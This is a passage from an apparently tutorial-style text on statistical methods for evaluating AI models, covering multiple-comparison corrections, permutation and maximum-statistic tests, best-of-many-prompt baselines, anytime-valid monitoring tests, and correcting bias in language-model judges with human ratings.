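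The *false discovery rate*, the average share of rejected null hypotheses that are actually true, is a more lenient target. Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard method for controlling it in 1995.

Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg both sort the p-values from smallest to largest and give each rank its own threshold. With n tests at the 5% level, Holm's threshold at rank k is 5%/(n − k + 1), and the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is k × 5%/n. Here are five invented p-values, from testing whether a new model is worse on five kinds of risk:

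| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 1.25% | 2% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 1.67% | 3% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 5 | 30% | 5% | 5% |

Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first one above its threshold, so it rejects two null hypotheses. Benjamini–Hochberg finds the last p-value at or below its threshold, here the fourth, and rejects that hypothesis and all those before it. It therefore rejects four, including the third, even though the third p-value, 3.2%, is above its threshold of 3%. Bonferroni would reject only the first.

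Holm's guarantee holds however the tests depend on each other. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positive correlation. For any other dependence among n tests, the evaluator can divide the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 2.28 for five tests.

The family-wise rate is the better target if a single false alarm would do serious harm, as with a public claim that a model deceives its users. For a first screening of 10,000 neurons, the false discovery rate usually makes more sense, because the researcher will examine the flagged neurons again and can tolerate a few false positives. But adding comparisons with obvious differences can make another result pass. For example, a p-value of 4% that is the smallest of five misses its Benjamini–Hochberg threshold of 1%. If the evaluator adds 15 such comparisons, the same p-value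 ranks 16th of 20, its threshold rises to 4%, and it passes. The evaluator should therefore decide which tests belong together before seeing the results.

### Making the search part of the metric

These corrections require a valid p-value for every comparison. Bonferroni and Holm also lose power when the comparisons are correlated. Neighbouring layers often give almost the same score, so testing 32 layers may create only a few independent chances of a false positive.

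With a custom metric, there is a more direct solution, which is to apply the null hypothesis to the whole procedure, including the selection. An evaluator who reports the best of 32 layers is using the metric "highest score over 32 layers", and needs the null distribution of that metric. Westfall and Young described this *maximum-statistic method* in a 1993 book:

1. Calculate the score for every comparison with the real labels, and note the highest.
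2. Shuffle the labels once, and apply that same shuffle to every comparison.
3. Recalculate every score and keep only the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Find the share of these maxima, counting the real one, that are at least as high as the real maximum. This is the p-value for the best comparison. The evaluator can compare the runners-up with the same set of maxima.

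Using the same shuffle for every comparison preserves the correlations between their scores. Suppose there are 20 comparisons whose scores each follow a normal distribution under the null hypothesis. If the scores are independent, the 5% threshold for the highest is 2.8 standard deviations above the chance value, almost the same as the Bonferroni threshold. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.9, the threshold is only about 2.2. Shuffling separately for each comparison would destroy the correlation and give 2.8 in both cases.

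The method must change when the search covers metrics on different scales. A severity from 0 to 10 would nearly always exceed a proportion from 0 to 1, so the proportion would rarely affect the maximum. The evaluator can convert each score to a p-value by ranking it among that metric's shuffled values, then use the smallest p-value instead of the highest score. The evaluator converts the scores from each shuffle in the same way.

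In the constructed severity example, this correction leaves the p-value for the average difference unchanged. For a claim about those eight scenarios only, that one-sided p-value was 4/256, or 1.6%. Suppose the evaluator also counted the scenarios in which the new version was worse. It was worse in seven of eight, and 9 of the 256 sign patterns give at least seven, so the p-value for the count is 3.5%.

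Because the evaluator reports the smaller p-value, they must count the sign patterns that would have produced 1.6% or less on either metric. Four patterns do so on the average. Only the pattern with all eight differences positive does so on the count, and it is already among the four, so the corrected p-value is still 1.6%. Bonferroni would double it to 3.1%.

### A search over layers: do capable models think alike?

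In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one learned from images and another from text. Gröger and colleagues re-examined the evidence in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

They used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions and 204 pairs of models. In each pair, a vision model processed the images and a language model processed the captions. Following the original study, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest similarity.

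Their global metrics, such as CKA, compare the two models' representations of all the inputs at once, while their local metrics compare only close neighbours. For each input, the main local metric finds the ten most similar other inputs according to each model and measures the share of inputs that the two lists have in common.

The formula in the opening section implies that the chance value of CKA rises with the width of the networks (the number of dimensions in their representations). Among the 204 pairs, the ratio of dimensions to inputs ran from 0.19 to 8, which would give chance values from 0.16 to 0.89 for Gaussian noise. Real representations vary mainly along a few directions, so their chance values are lower but still tend to rise with width. More capable models tend to be wider, so chance alone could make CKA rise with capability. The chance value for neighbour overlap is k/(n −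 1) = 10/1,023, or 0.0098, at any width.

Depth adds to the problem because deeper models have more layer pairs to search. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues prove that, if the chance scores have thin enough tails, the expected maximum exceeds the chance value by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where M is the number of layer pairs and σ describes how much a single score varies. In their simulations with random numbers in place of representations, the highest CKA was clearly greater for 128 layers than for two. Some inflation remained when they corrected each layer pair separately and then took the maximum. It disappeared only when they corrected the maximum itself.

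They did so with the maximum-statistic method, shuffling which caption goes with which image and using the same shuffle for all layers. They then turned the result into a *calibrated score*:

calibrated score = (s − τ)/(s_max − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Here s is the highest similarity over all layer pairs, s_max is the largest value the metric can take (usually 1), and τ is the significance threshold. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5, and 0.56 if τ is 0.1. A perfect match stays at 1. Shuffling doesn't require running the models again, so 200 shuffles of one layer pair took 20 milliseconds for CKA on an old graphics card.

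The researchers then measured how strongly each metric correlated with the language models' capability, before and after calibration:

| Metric | Type | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | Global | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA (unbiased version) | Global | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after rotating one representation onto the other) | Global | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | Local | 0.85 | 0.84 |
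| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | Local | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend barely changed for neighbour overlap but weakened for the global metrics. A version of CKA that depends on exact distances between close neighbours showed no similarity above chance for most pairs of models. The models' representations therefore seem to be converging on which inputs are close together, but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

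They write that the global trend largely disappears. This description fits unbiased CKA better than linear CKA, whose correlation of 0.45 is still moderate. The correlation also depends on the choice of models. The RV coefficient is mathematically the same as linear CKA here, but they calculated it for only 48 of the pairs, and its correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.31.

A trend can disappear while the models remain similar. With 500 shuffles per pair, all 204 pairs had p-values below 5% on both the main global and main local metrics, so even the least capable models showed some similarity.

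Testing 204 pairs requires a second correction, for which Gröger and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg. This correction can miss real relationships if there are too few shuffles. They recommend at least 200, and with 200 the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or 0.50%. The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold at rank k is k × 5%/204, which first reaches 0.50% at rank 21, so the procedure can't reject any null hypothesis unless at least 21 pairs have very small p-values. If 20 pairs were strongly related and the other 184 clearly weren't, it would miss all 20.

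With 500 shuffles, the smallest number of pairs that Benjamini–Hochberg can find significant falls to nine. Holm's method needs at least 4,079 shuffles before it can find any pair significant. These limits did not affect the study's result, because every p-value was below 5%, and in that case Benjamini–Hochberg finds every pair significant.

Gröger and colleagues note that nobody knows the true similarity of two networks, so the calibrated scores are evidence for or against convergence, but not proof. They also note that the shuffles assume exchangeable inputs, so any groups of related images would have to stay together during shuffling.

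A later paper, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), raises the more serious objection that layers of the same model have different chance values. With the real pairing, the highest score may come from a layer with a low chance value. After shuffling, it tends to come from the layer with the highest chance value, so calibration subtracts that layer's chance value from a score that another layer may have produced.

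In this invented example, the real maximum in both models comes from a layer with a chance value of 0.1, and for simplicity τ equals the highest chance value of any layer:

| Model | Highest raw score | Highest chance value of any layer | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Large | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The raw score rises with model size and the calibrated score falls, even though the best layer does become more similar. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the trend was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after. When the researchers calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

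This objection applies to the calibrated score as a measure of how similar two models are, but not to the p-values, because the maximum still has the right null distribution. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that unbiased CKA has a chance value of zero at every layer, so uneven chance values can't explain why unbiased CKA's trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01 in the original results.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) kept the calibration but disputed the claim that only local structure converges. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, the network that connects all the inputs with the shortest total length, and then counted the links that two models share. This overlap still rose with capability after calibration, and they took this as evidence of global convergence. However, Shi, Han and colleagues found that about 88%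 of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the metric mostly repeats the local result. Growth in neighbour overlap is the only finding that all three papers support.

### The best of many prompts

Evaluators often try many prompts and report the one that works best. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, proposed comparing its score with the best of equally many random guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n questions right, the expected best accuracy among t guessers is

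(1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ]

with the sum running over k from 0 to n. The term in brackets is the probability that the best guesser gets exactly k right. On 100 yes-or-no questions, one guesser averages 50%, but the best of ten averages 57.5%.

To get a p-value, the evaluator calculates 1 − F(k − 1)ᵗ, the probability that at least one of t guessers gets k or more right. A score of 60 out of 100 has a p-value of 2.8% for a single prompt, 25% for the best of ten and 99.7% for the best of 200. The score needed for significance at the 5% level rises from 59 for one prompt to 68 for the best of 200.

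Yauney and Mimno tested six language models with about 7 billion parameters each, compressed to 4 bits, on 16 multiple-choice tasks. The prompts contained one, two or four worked examples, and the researchers tried up to 200 selections of examples for each number. In 255 of 288 experiments, the best prompt beat the average random guesser. In 56 of those 255, or 22%, it did not beat the expected best score among as many random guessers as there were prompts. These models are far weaker than current ones, and the correction is unnecessary for a model that scores 95%. It still matters for tasks at the edge of what a model can do, where evaluators look for new dangerous abilities.

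The 22% probably understates the problem, because a result can beat the expected best without being significant. Roughly half of all searches with pure guessers would beat it. However, four of the 16 tasks, including one on naming films from emoji, accounted for 44 of the 56 disagreements.

The stricter baseline makes more difference when researchers try more prompts or use fewer test questions. When Yauney and Mimno reanalysed other researchers' published results with only ten prompts per task, 3% to 6% of the scores above the ordinary baseline fell below the stricter one. In a study with 320 prompt formats, 10% did, even though each task had 1,000 questions.

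The formula treats the prompts as independent guessers. But a model tends to give similar answers to similar prompts, so 200 prompts offer fewer than 200 separate chances of a lucky score, which makes the formula too strict. The formula can also be too lenient. If "yes" is the correct answer to 60 of 100 questions, a prompt that makes the model always say "yes" scores 60% even if the model has no ability at the task, and this beats the 57.5% expected from the best of ten guessers.

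The maximum-statistic method deals with both problems. The evaluator saves the answers to every prompt, shuffles the answer key, marks all the prompts against the shuffled key and keeps the best score. Scores for similar prompts still rise and fall together. The prompt that always produces "yes" still scores 60%, so no shuffled maximum can be lower than that. The same procedure works for any score that compares answers with a key.

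### Looking at the data as they arrive

An evaluator may test after every batch of answers and stop when the result becomes significant. This is also a search, over stopping times. If nothing has changed and the batches are equal in size, a two-sided test at the 5% level has these false-alarm rates:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
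| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

The false-alarm rate grows more slowly than for independent tests because each look includes the earlier data, but it approaches 100% if the looks never end. Monitoring a deployed model can involve thousands of looks. *Who Drifted* (2026) repeated an ordinary test on recent data after every observation, a practice it describes as the industry standard. On two datasets, the test raised a false alarm in 75% and 67% of the streams in which nothing changed. The test seemed quick to detect real changes partly because some of its alarms came before the change.

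If the number of looks is fixed, the evaluator can include them all in the null distribution. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) monitors the quality of a model's answers during a long conversation by averaging the last 20 scores at each turn. It runs the monitor on whole conversations in which quality does not change, then chooses the most sensitive threshold at which no more than 5% of them produce any alarm. This is the maximum-statistic method with turns in place of layers. For a test with five planned looks at equal intervals, a standard solution is to require a p-value below about 1.6% at each look.

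Neither approach works if the evaluator wants to be free to continue indefinitely, but an *anytime-valid* test does. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability of the gambler's wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. An evaluator who rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter how often they look at the results or when they stop the test.

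Suppose an old and a new version of a model answer the same prompts, and a reviewer decides which answer is more harmful. Under the null hypothesis, each version is equally likely to be worse. The gambler always bets half of the current wealth on the new version being worse, so the wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if the new version is worse and by 0.5 if the old one is. These factors average 1 under the null hypothesis. If the new version is worse on eight prompts in a row, the wealth reaches 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6 and triggers an alarm. If the new version is worse on 80% of prompts, an alarm takes about 17 prompts on average.

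Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied this idea to checking whether a model's behaviour has changed since its last safety evaluation. The original and the current model answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ chooses the bets. After each prompt, the wealth changes by the factor

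(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/exp(ε)

where b is the original model's score, b′ is the current model's score, and ε is a tolerance. The network learns from earlier prompts which scores distinguish the two models, and its output always lies between −½ and ½, so the wealth can't become negative. It must place each bet before it learns from the new scores, since otherwise it could bet on results it has already seen.

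If ε is zero, the null hypothesis is that both models' scores have the same distribution. A larger ε allows for small changes, as do the tolerances in the section on null hypotheses. However, ε measures how well a network of the chosen kind can tell the two sets of scores apart, so its practical meaning is hard to judge. A rejection also doesn't show that the model has become more toxic, because the test detects changes in either direction.

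For the strict version of the test, the researchers removed the safety training from three models and saved ten altered copies of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the copies most like the original in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 prompts. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% throughout, but this check used only 24 runs per model. Even zero false alarms in 24 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 11.7%, so the mathematical proof is a better reason to trust the test.

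Anytime-valid tests usually need more data than a test at a single planned time. In *What Changed?* (2026), a betting test raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes. According to the paper, the false-alarm guarantee covers only the period up to the first alarm. If the monitor restarts after each alarm at the full 5% level, each restart adds a further chance of a false alarm of up to 5%. The evaluator can instead halve the level each time, starting with 2.5% for the first period and 1.25% for the second, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

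### Choices that nobody recorded

Every correction above requires a record of what the evaluator tried, and published papers rarely provide one. Yauney and Mimno randomly sampled 20 papers on prompts with worked examples from a 2023 language-processing conference. Six reported using several prompts, three of those stated that their score was the best one, and only one reported how many times it had used the data to choose among prompts.

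Evaluators make many choices that don't feel like a search. An evaluator might look at the answers, decide that two scenarios were badly written, switch from the average severity to the worst of five, and then run a single test. With different answers, they might have kept the scenarios and the average. Five such decisions with two options each allow 32 analyses. If the analyses were independent and each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 81%. They overlap, so the true chance is lower, but nobody can calculate it because nobody knows what the evaluator would have done with other data.

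Held-out data solve this problem without any record of the search. The evaluator sets part of the data aside, searches freely in the rest, chooses one metric and one prompt, and tests that combination once on the held-out part. The false-alarm rate is correct however long the search was. The held-out score is also a fairer estimate of performance. On 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of 200 random guessers scores about 64% but averages 50% on new questions.

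The split has to keep each resampling unit whole. If two variations of the same scenario end up on opposite sides, the held-out part is no longer independent of the search. Splitting also reduces power. With only four families of scenarios, as in the severity example, it would leave too few on either side, so writing new scenarios after the search is the better option. An evaluator who returns to searching after a disappointing held-out result needs a fresh held-out set for the next test.

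Yauney and Mimno suggest using their stricter baseline to decide whether a prompt is worth testing on held-out data. They used 75% of each task to search for a prompt, then predicted from its search score whether it would beat chance on the other 25%. The stricter baseline produced fewer false positives than the ordinary one, but slightly fewer of its predictions were correct overall (79% compared with 82%). It is therefore useful mainly when held-out data are scarce and testing a bad prompt is worse than missing a good one.

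Writing the analysis plan before collecting the data removes the freedom to choose an analysis afterwards. The plan should state the null hypothesis, the metric, the resampling unit, the rule for discarding answers, the threshold and how many times the evaluator will look at the data. A dated public copy, known as a *preregistration*, lets readers check that the evaluator followed the plan.

Evaluators who follow a plan can still look for failures that nobody thought to include in it, which may be the most important ones. The plan only requires them to label such findings as exploratory and confirm them on new data. Shi, Han and colleagues did this in part of their study of representations. After a first experiment with trained networks, they formulated two further predictions and preregistered a second experiment to test them.

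## Metrics scored by a language model

Many evaluations rely on a *judge*, a language model that scores another model's outputs. A significance test can show that two models' scores differ, but the difference may arise because the judge gives higher scores to one model's style. The conclusion about the models can therefore be false even if the evaluator preregistered the test and used the correct null distribution.

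### How a judge's bias becomes a significant result

Suppose two models answer the same 400 questions equally well on average, but one writes longer answers and the judge scores them 0.3 points higher on average because of their length. Across questions, the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 2, so the average difference has a standard error of 2/√400 = 0.1. An average difference of 0.3 is three standard errors from zero, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.003.

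More data make matters worse, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same:

| Questions | Standard error | False-alarm rate of a two-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 32% |
| 400 | 0.1 | 85% |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | over 99.9% |

Shuffling doesn't correct for the judge's bias. Flipping the signs of the differences shows how the average would vary if the judge treated both models alike. This judge doesn't, so the test correctly rejects that null hypothesis, but the rejection doesn't show which answers are better. Without human ratings, an evaluator can only allow for a bias of plausible size. If earlier studies suggest that length adds at most 0.5 points, the null hypothesis should be that the judge's average difference is at most 0.5.

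A bias that adds the same amount to both models' scores cancels out when the evaluator compares the models, but not when the evaluator compares a score with a fixed threshold. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studied a judge whose instructions included a few sample verdicts. When most of the samples were acceptances, the judge inflated measured accuracy by 26.8 points on NExT-QA, a set of questions about videos. An equal skew towards rejections had no such effect.

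This kind of leniency also distorts comparisons between models, because a model with more wrong answers gains more from it. If a judge accepts all right answers and 40% of wrong ones, models with true accuracies of 60% and 80% score 76% and 88%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.

A judge's random errors can bias a custom metric even if they average zero. For example, if a metric takes the highest of five severity scores, that score usually includes a positive error. If the five answers are equally severe and the judge's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is on average 1.16 points too high. If the standard deviation is 1.5 for one model, perhaps because its answers are harder to read, that model's highest score is on average 0.58 points above an equally safe model's.

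### Why high agreement is no protection

Researchers usually defend a judge by reporting how well its scores agree with human ratings on a sample. A common measure for yes-or-no labels is Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Weighted κ treats near misses on a rating scale as partial agreement. Landis and Koch labeled a κ above 0.61 "substantial" and one above about 0.8 "almost perfect", and these labels are widely used.

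Arawjo simulated evaluations in which the groups did not truly differ. The simulated judges had faults that researchers have documented in real ones, such as favouring one group, rewarding length, avoiding the ends of the scale or occasionally making large errors. One set of simulations varied these faults one at a time. Another combined different amounts of bias and random error with different sample sizes, for a total of 2,046 scenarios per test, each simulated 200 times.

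Nine standard tests at the 5% level had average false-alarm rates of 15% to 17% on the raw judge scores in the combined set. On real judge data, the rates were 57% to 97%, but this was a deliberately hard case in which a different judge scored each group.

When Arawjo sorted the simulations by the judge's agreement with the human ratings, higher agreement often went with more false alarms:

| Type of score | Agreement measure | False-alarm rate on raw judge scores |
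|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | Weighted κ, or an intraclass correlation (ICC) that penalises differences in level | Highest at agreement of about 0.80 to 0.90, and back to 5% only above 0.99 |
| Continuous scores | Pearson correlation | Rises steadily with agreement |
| Yes-or-no labels | Cohen's κ | Falls with agreement, but can still be about 37% at a κ of 0.81 |

With unbiased judges, the rate stayed near 5% at every level of agreement.

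Random errors in a judge's scores lower its agreement with human ratings, but they also make its bias less likely to cause a false alarm. Suppose the judge in the 400-question example makes no random errors, so that within each model its scores have a correlation of 1 with the human ratings. The false-alarm rate is then 85%. Adding enough random error to lower the correlation to 0.5 doubles the standard error and reduces the rate to 32%. At a correlation of 0.2, the rate is 9%. A noisy judge still isn't preferable, because a test on its scores would also miss most real differences.

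Measures that penalise differences in level barely change when the bias is this small. In the version without random errors, the ICC is still about 0.99 if the quality of individual answers has a standard deviation of 1.4.

Arawjo also showed how a careful researcher could publish a false finding. The data were 860 real essays on four topics by American students learning English. Trained raters' average scores were nearly the same for each topic, from 3.06 to 3.15 on a five-point scale (p = 0.47). Six language models from different providers also scored every essay, and Arawjo averaged their scores.

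Checking these averages against human ratings of 30 random essays per topic would have given a weighted κ of 0.66, which counts as substantial agreement. But a test on the judges' scores gives p = 0.0002 for a difference between topics, and three of the six pairs of topics differ significantly even after Holm's correction. These differences arise mainly because the judges scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low.

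Correcting for the judges' bias with the method described below raised the p-value to 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of essays for human rating. The uncorrected test found a significant difference every time, because it uses only the judges' raw scores and not the human ratings. The corrected analysis gave a significant result in 3.7% of the repetitions, as did an analysis of the human ratings alone. The example shows that such false findings can happen, but not how common they are, because Arawjo chose these topics for their close human scores.

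A bias can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated example, new instructions improved a writing assistant by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale but made its text shorter. The judge gave longer text higher scores, so it rated the new version 0.08 points lower, even though the judge's ICC with the human ratings was 0.83. Correcting the estimate with human ratings for 15 items gave an improvement of 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32). Over 60 repetitions, the correction revealed the improvement about 63% of the time.

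### What agreement measures are good for

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes stricter cutoffs for evaluations of AI agents. They use Krippendorff's α, an agreement measure that works for any number of raters:

- at least 0.67 for exploratory tests of capability
- at least 0.70 for scores of safety, bias, fairness and risk
- at least 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed or complies with regulations

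Caban rejects Landis and Koch's labels as a standard for AI judges because the labels come from behavioural research with human raters. Caban also surveys 55 publications on agent evaluation, 26 of which reported no agreement measure that corrects for chance. Caban picked the publications by hand, so that share may not hold for the whole field.

Higher cutoffs don't solve the problem Arawjo found. For two raters on a numerical scale, α is nearly the same as the ICC, so a judge that just meets the strictest cutoff may be in the range with the most false alarms. Caban also warns that raters who see the same distorted input can agree perfectly and all be wrong. The cutoffs are sensible minimum standards, but meeting them doesn't justify a significance test on the judge's raw scores.

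If two careful raters often disagree about what counts as severe, no judge can be accurate, so measuring agreement between people is a useful check on the task itself. Agreement between people and the judge shows how useful the judge's scores are after the evaluator corrects them.

It can also help decide whether a language model could replace one member of a panel of annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether swapping one human rating per item for the model's rating lowers the panel's agreement by more than a tolerance. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Letting each model use its best prompting technique raised this to 95, but some of that increase may come from picking the best of several results. A model that passes may still have a small bias towards one of the systems being compared.

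### Correcting for the judge's errors

Epidemiologists met this problem long before language models existed. A screening test misses some patients and flags some healthy people, so the share of positive results is not the share of people with the disease. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978:

true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate)/(true positive rate − false positive rate)

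If a toxicity classifier flags 10% of a model's answers, and it flags 90% of toxic answers and 5% of harmless ones, the true rate is 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%. In 2018, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang studied how to remove the bias from automatic metrics for generated text with the help of human ratings. Angelopoulos and colleagues published a more general method in 2023, called *prediction-powered inference*, which works for any kind of score. For a comparison of two models, its basic version has five steps:

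1. Have the judge score both models' answers to all N questions.
2. Choose n of the questions at random, and have people rate both answers to each without knowing which model wrote them.
3. For each of these n questions, subtract the human difference between the models from the judge's difference. The average result estimates the judge's bias.
4. Average the judge's differences over the remaining N − n questions, and subtract the estimated bias.
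5. Square the standard errors of the two averages, add them and take the square root. This is the standard error of the corrected difference.

Here is an invented example with 600 questions, 100 of which have human ratings:

| Quantity | Average | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's difference on the 500 unrated questions | 0.30 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Judge's difference minus human difference on the 100 rated questions | 0.28 | 1.71 | 0.17 |
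| Corrected difference | 0.02 | | 0.19 |

The 95% interval runs from −0.36 to 0.40, so there is no evidence that either model is better. If the judge's average difference on the rated questions was 0.34, a test on its raw scores for all 600 questions would have given a p-value of about 0.0002. Subtracting the bias but skipping step 5 gives the right estimate with a standard error less than half the correct size.

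If the human differences also have a standard deviation of 2, the 100 human ratings alone would have given a standard error of 0.20, so the judge has added almost nothing. A worse judge would even have made the result less precise. A refined version therefore gives the judge's scores a weight λ:

corrected difference = human average + λ × (judge's average on unrated questions − judge's average on rated questions)

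With λ = 1, this is the basic version, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The most precise result comes from

λ = r × (s_human/s_judge)/(1 + n/(N − n))

where r is the correlation between the human and judge differences, and s_human and s_judge are their standard deviations. In the example, r is 0.63 and λ is 0.53. The human average on the rated questions is 0.06, so the corrected difference is 0.06 + 0.53 × (0.30 − 0.34) = 0.04. The standard error falls to 0.16, which is what 150 human-rated questions would have given without a judge. In general, the judge multiplies the value of the human labels by

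1/(1 − r²(1 − n/N))

With r² = 0.4, n = 100 and N = 600, this is 1/(1 − 0.4 × 5/6) = 1.5.

Adding judge scores soon stops helping. With r² = 0.4, even an unlimited number of them gives 100 human labels the precision of only about 167. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if r² is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.6, and not worth using if r² is below 0.2. A κ of 0.6 is close to Landis and Koch's threshold for substantial agreement, but Arawjo's cutoff only predicts how much labelling the judge will save, and the correction is necessary whether or not the judge meets it.

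In a paired comparison, r is the correlation between the metric and human scores on differences between two models' answers, which are harder to judge than single answers. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured metrics' correlation with human scores on six sets of machine translations. Averaged over many automatic metrics, it was 0.27 to 0.43 for single translations and 0.17 to 0.25 for differences between two systems. At a correlation of 0.25, adding the metric's scores to 100 human labels gives at most the precision of 107 labels alone. Pairing was still the better design in nearly every case.

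In the same experiments, 95% intervals computed from the raw scores of GEMBA, a judge based on a language model, contained the true difference in human scores only about 30% of the time. After correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human scores alone.

### When the correction fails

**The labels are not a random sample.** The correction assumes that the judge's average bias is the same on rated and unrated items. This assumption fails if people rate only the answers that look suspicious. In Arawjo's simulations of such selective labelling, the corrected paired t-test had an average false-alarm rate of 5.4%, but the rate reached 22% in the worst scenario. For the Friedman test, which compares ranks across several systems, it reached 59%. When random labelling is impossible, Arawjo recommends using paired tests and stating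 how the evaluator chose the items.

Reusing the rated items to improve the judge's prompt causes a similar error. The judge then does better on those items than on the rest, so the evaluator underestimates the judge's bias. Avoiding this error requires separate items for tuning the prompt and for the correction.

**There are too few labels.** Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each system and sets a minimum of 15. With so few, the estimate of λ is itself uncertain, and the usual formula for the standard error ignores this. Perfect agreement on 30 items gives a standard error of zero, as no failures in 30 prompts does, although the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 9.5%. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items for each system, with the smallest possible error in each direction.

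**The human labels may be wrong.** The method corrects the judge towards the human raters. If the raters also give longer answers undeserved credit, the corrected scores for those answers will still be too high. Averaging several raters reduces random disagreement but can't remove a bias they share.

### A permutation test for corrected scores

The standard error above relies on a normal approximation, which is doubtful for a small number of human labels or unusual scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi therefore extended the sign-flipping test to corrected scores:

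1. For each question, calculate the judge's difference between the two models and, if people rated the answers, the human difference.
2. Subtract the judge's average difference from each of the judge's differences, so that they average zero.
3. Calculate the corrected difference, including the weight λ.
4. Flip a coin for each question. On tails, reverse the signs of its judge and human differences together.
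5. Recalculate the corrected difference, including λ, and repeat steps 4 and 5 many times.
6. Calculate the p-value with the "plus one" formula.

Flipping both signs together preserves the relationship between judge and human scores. Step 2 is necessary because a biased judge's differences don't average zero even when the models are equally good. If they average 0.3, random flips turn that constant offset into a mixture of 0.3 and −0.3, which adds variation the real data don't have. In simulations without this step, the test was too cautious.

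Gao, Sicilia and Shi compared the new test with the normal approximation in simulations with 20 human-rated and 800 unrated items and no true difference. The nominal level was 5%, and the ranges cover three distributions with different tails:

| Correlation between human and judge differences | False-alarm rate, normal approximation | False-alarm rate, permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.9% to 8.8% | 4.8% to 5.1% |
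| 0.7 | 10.4% to 12.3% | 4.8% to 5.0% |

The normal approximation did worse with the better judge. Its false positive rate fell to between 4.1% and 5.2% when the researchers used the true variances and covariance, so the main problem was estimating these quantities from 20 labels. The permutation test recalculates λ after every set of flips, so its null distribution includes the uncertainty from estimating them. On the translation data, the permutation test had less power than the normal approximation, especially with few labels, but more than a permutation test on the human ratings alone.

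The test assumes that the human and judge differences are jointly symmetric around their averages. The simulations used only symmetric distributions, so they don't show what happens when this assumption fails. Safety scores with rare, severe failures often violate this assumption and the similar one behind ordinary sign flips. Step 2 also uses an estimated average, so the false-alarm rate is no longer exactly guaranteed in small samples.

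The published method covers only metrics that average over items. The worst-of-five severity from the constructed example qualifies because it is an average over scenarios. However, people must rate all ten answers to each scenario they label, because the answer that the judge scored highest may not be the worst. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) deals with a similar mismatch in search engines, where people rate single documents but the metric applies to the whole list of results for a query. For a claim about new themes, the resampling unit is still the family, so the evaluator also has to choose whole families for human rating.

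## Checking the test and choosing the sample size

Many tests for custom metrics are only approximately valid, and even an exact test can contain a programming error. An evaluator can measure a test's false-alarm rate by running it on data for which the null hypothesis is true.

1. Produce a dataset in which the null hypothesis is true, with the same size and structure as the real one. It could come from the same model answering twice, from real data with shuffled labels or from control runs.
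2. Run the whole pipeline on it, including any filtering, judging, tuning and choice of the best layer or prompt, and record the p-value.
3. Repeat both steps several hundred times.
4. Find the share of p-values at or below 1%, 5% and 10%. In a valid test, these shares are close to 1%, 5% and 10%, or lower.
5. Plot the p-values. If the metric can take many values, about a tenth of them should fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1.
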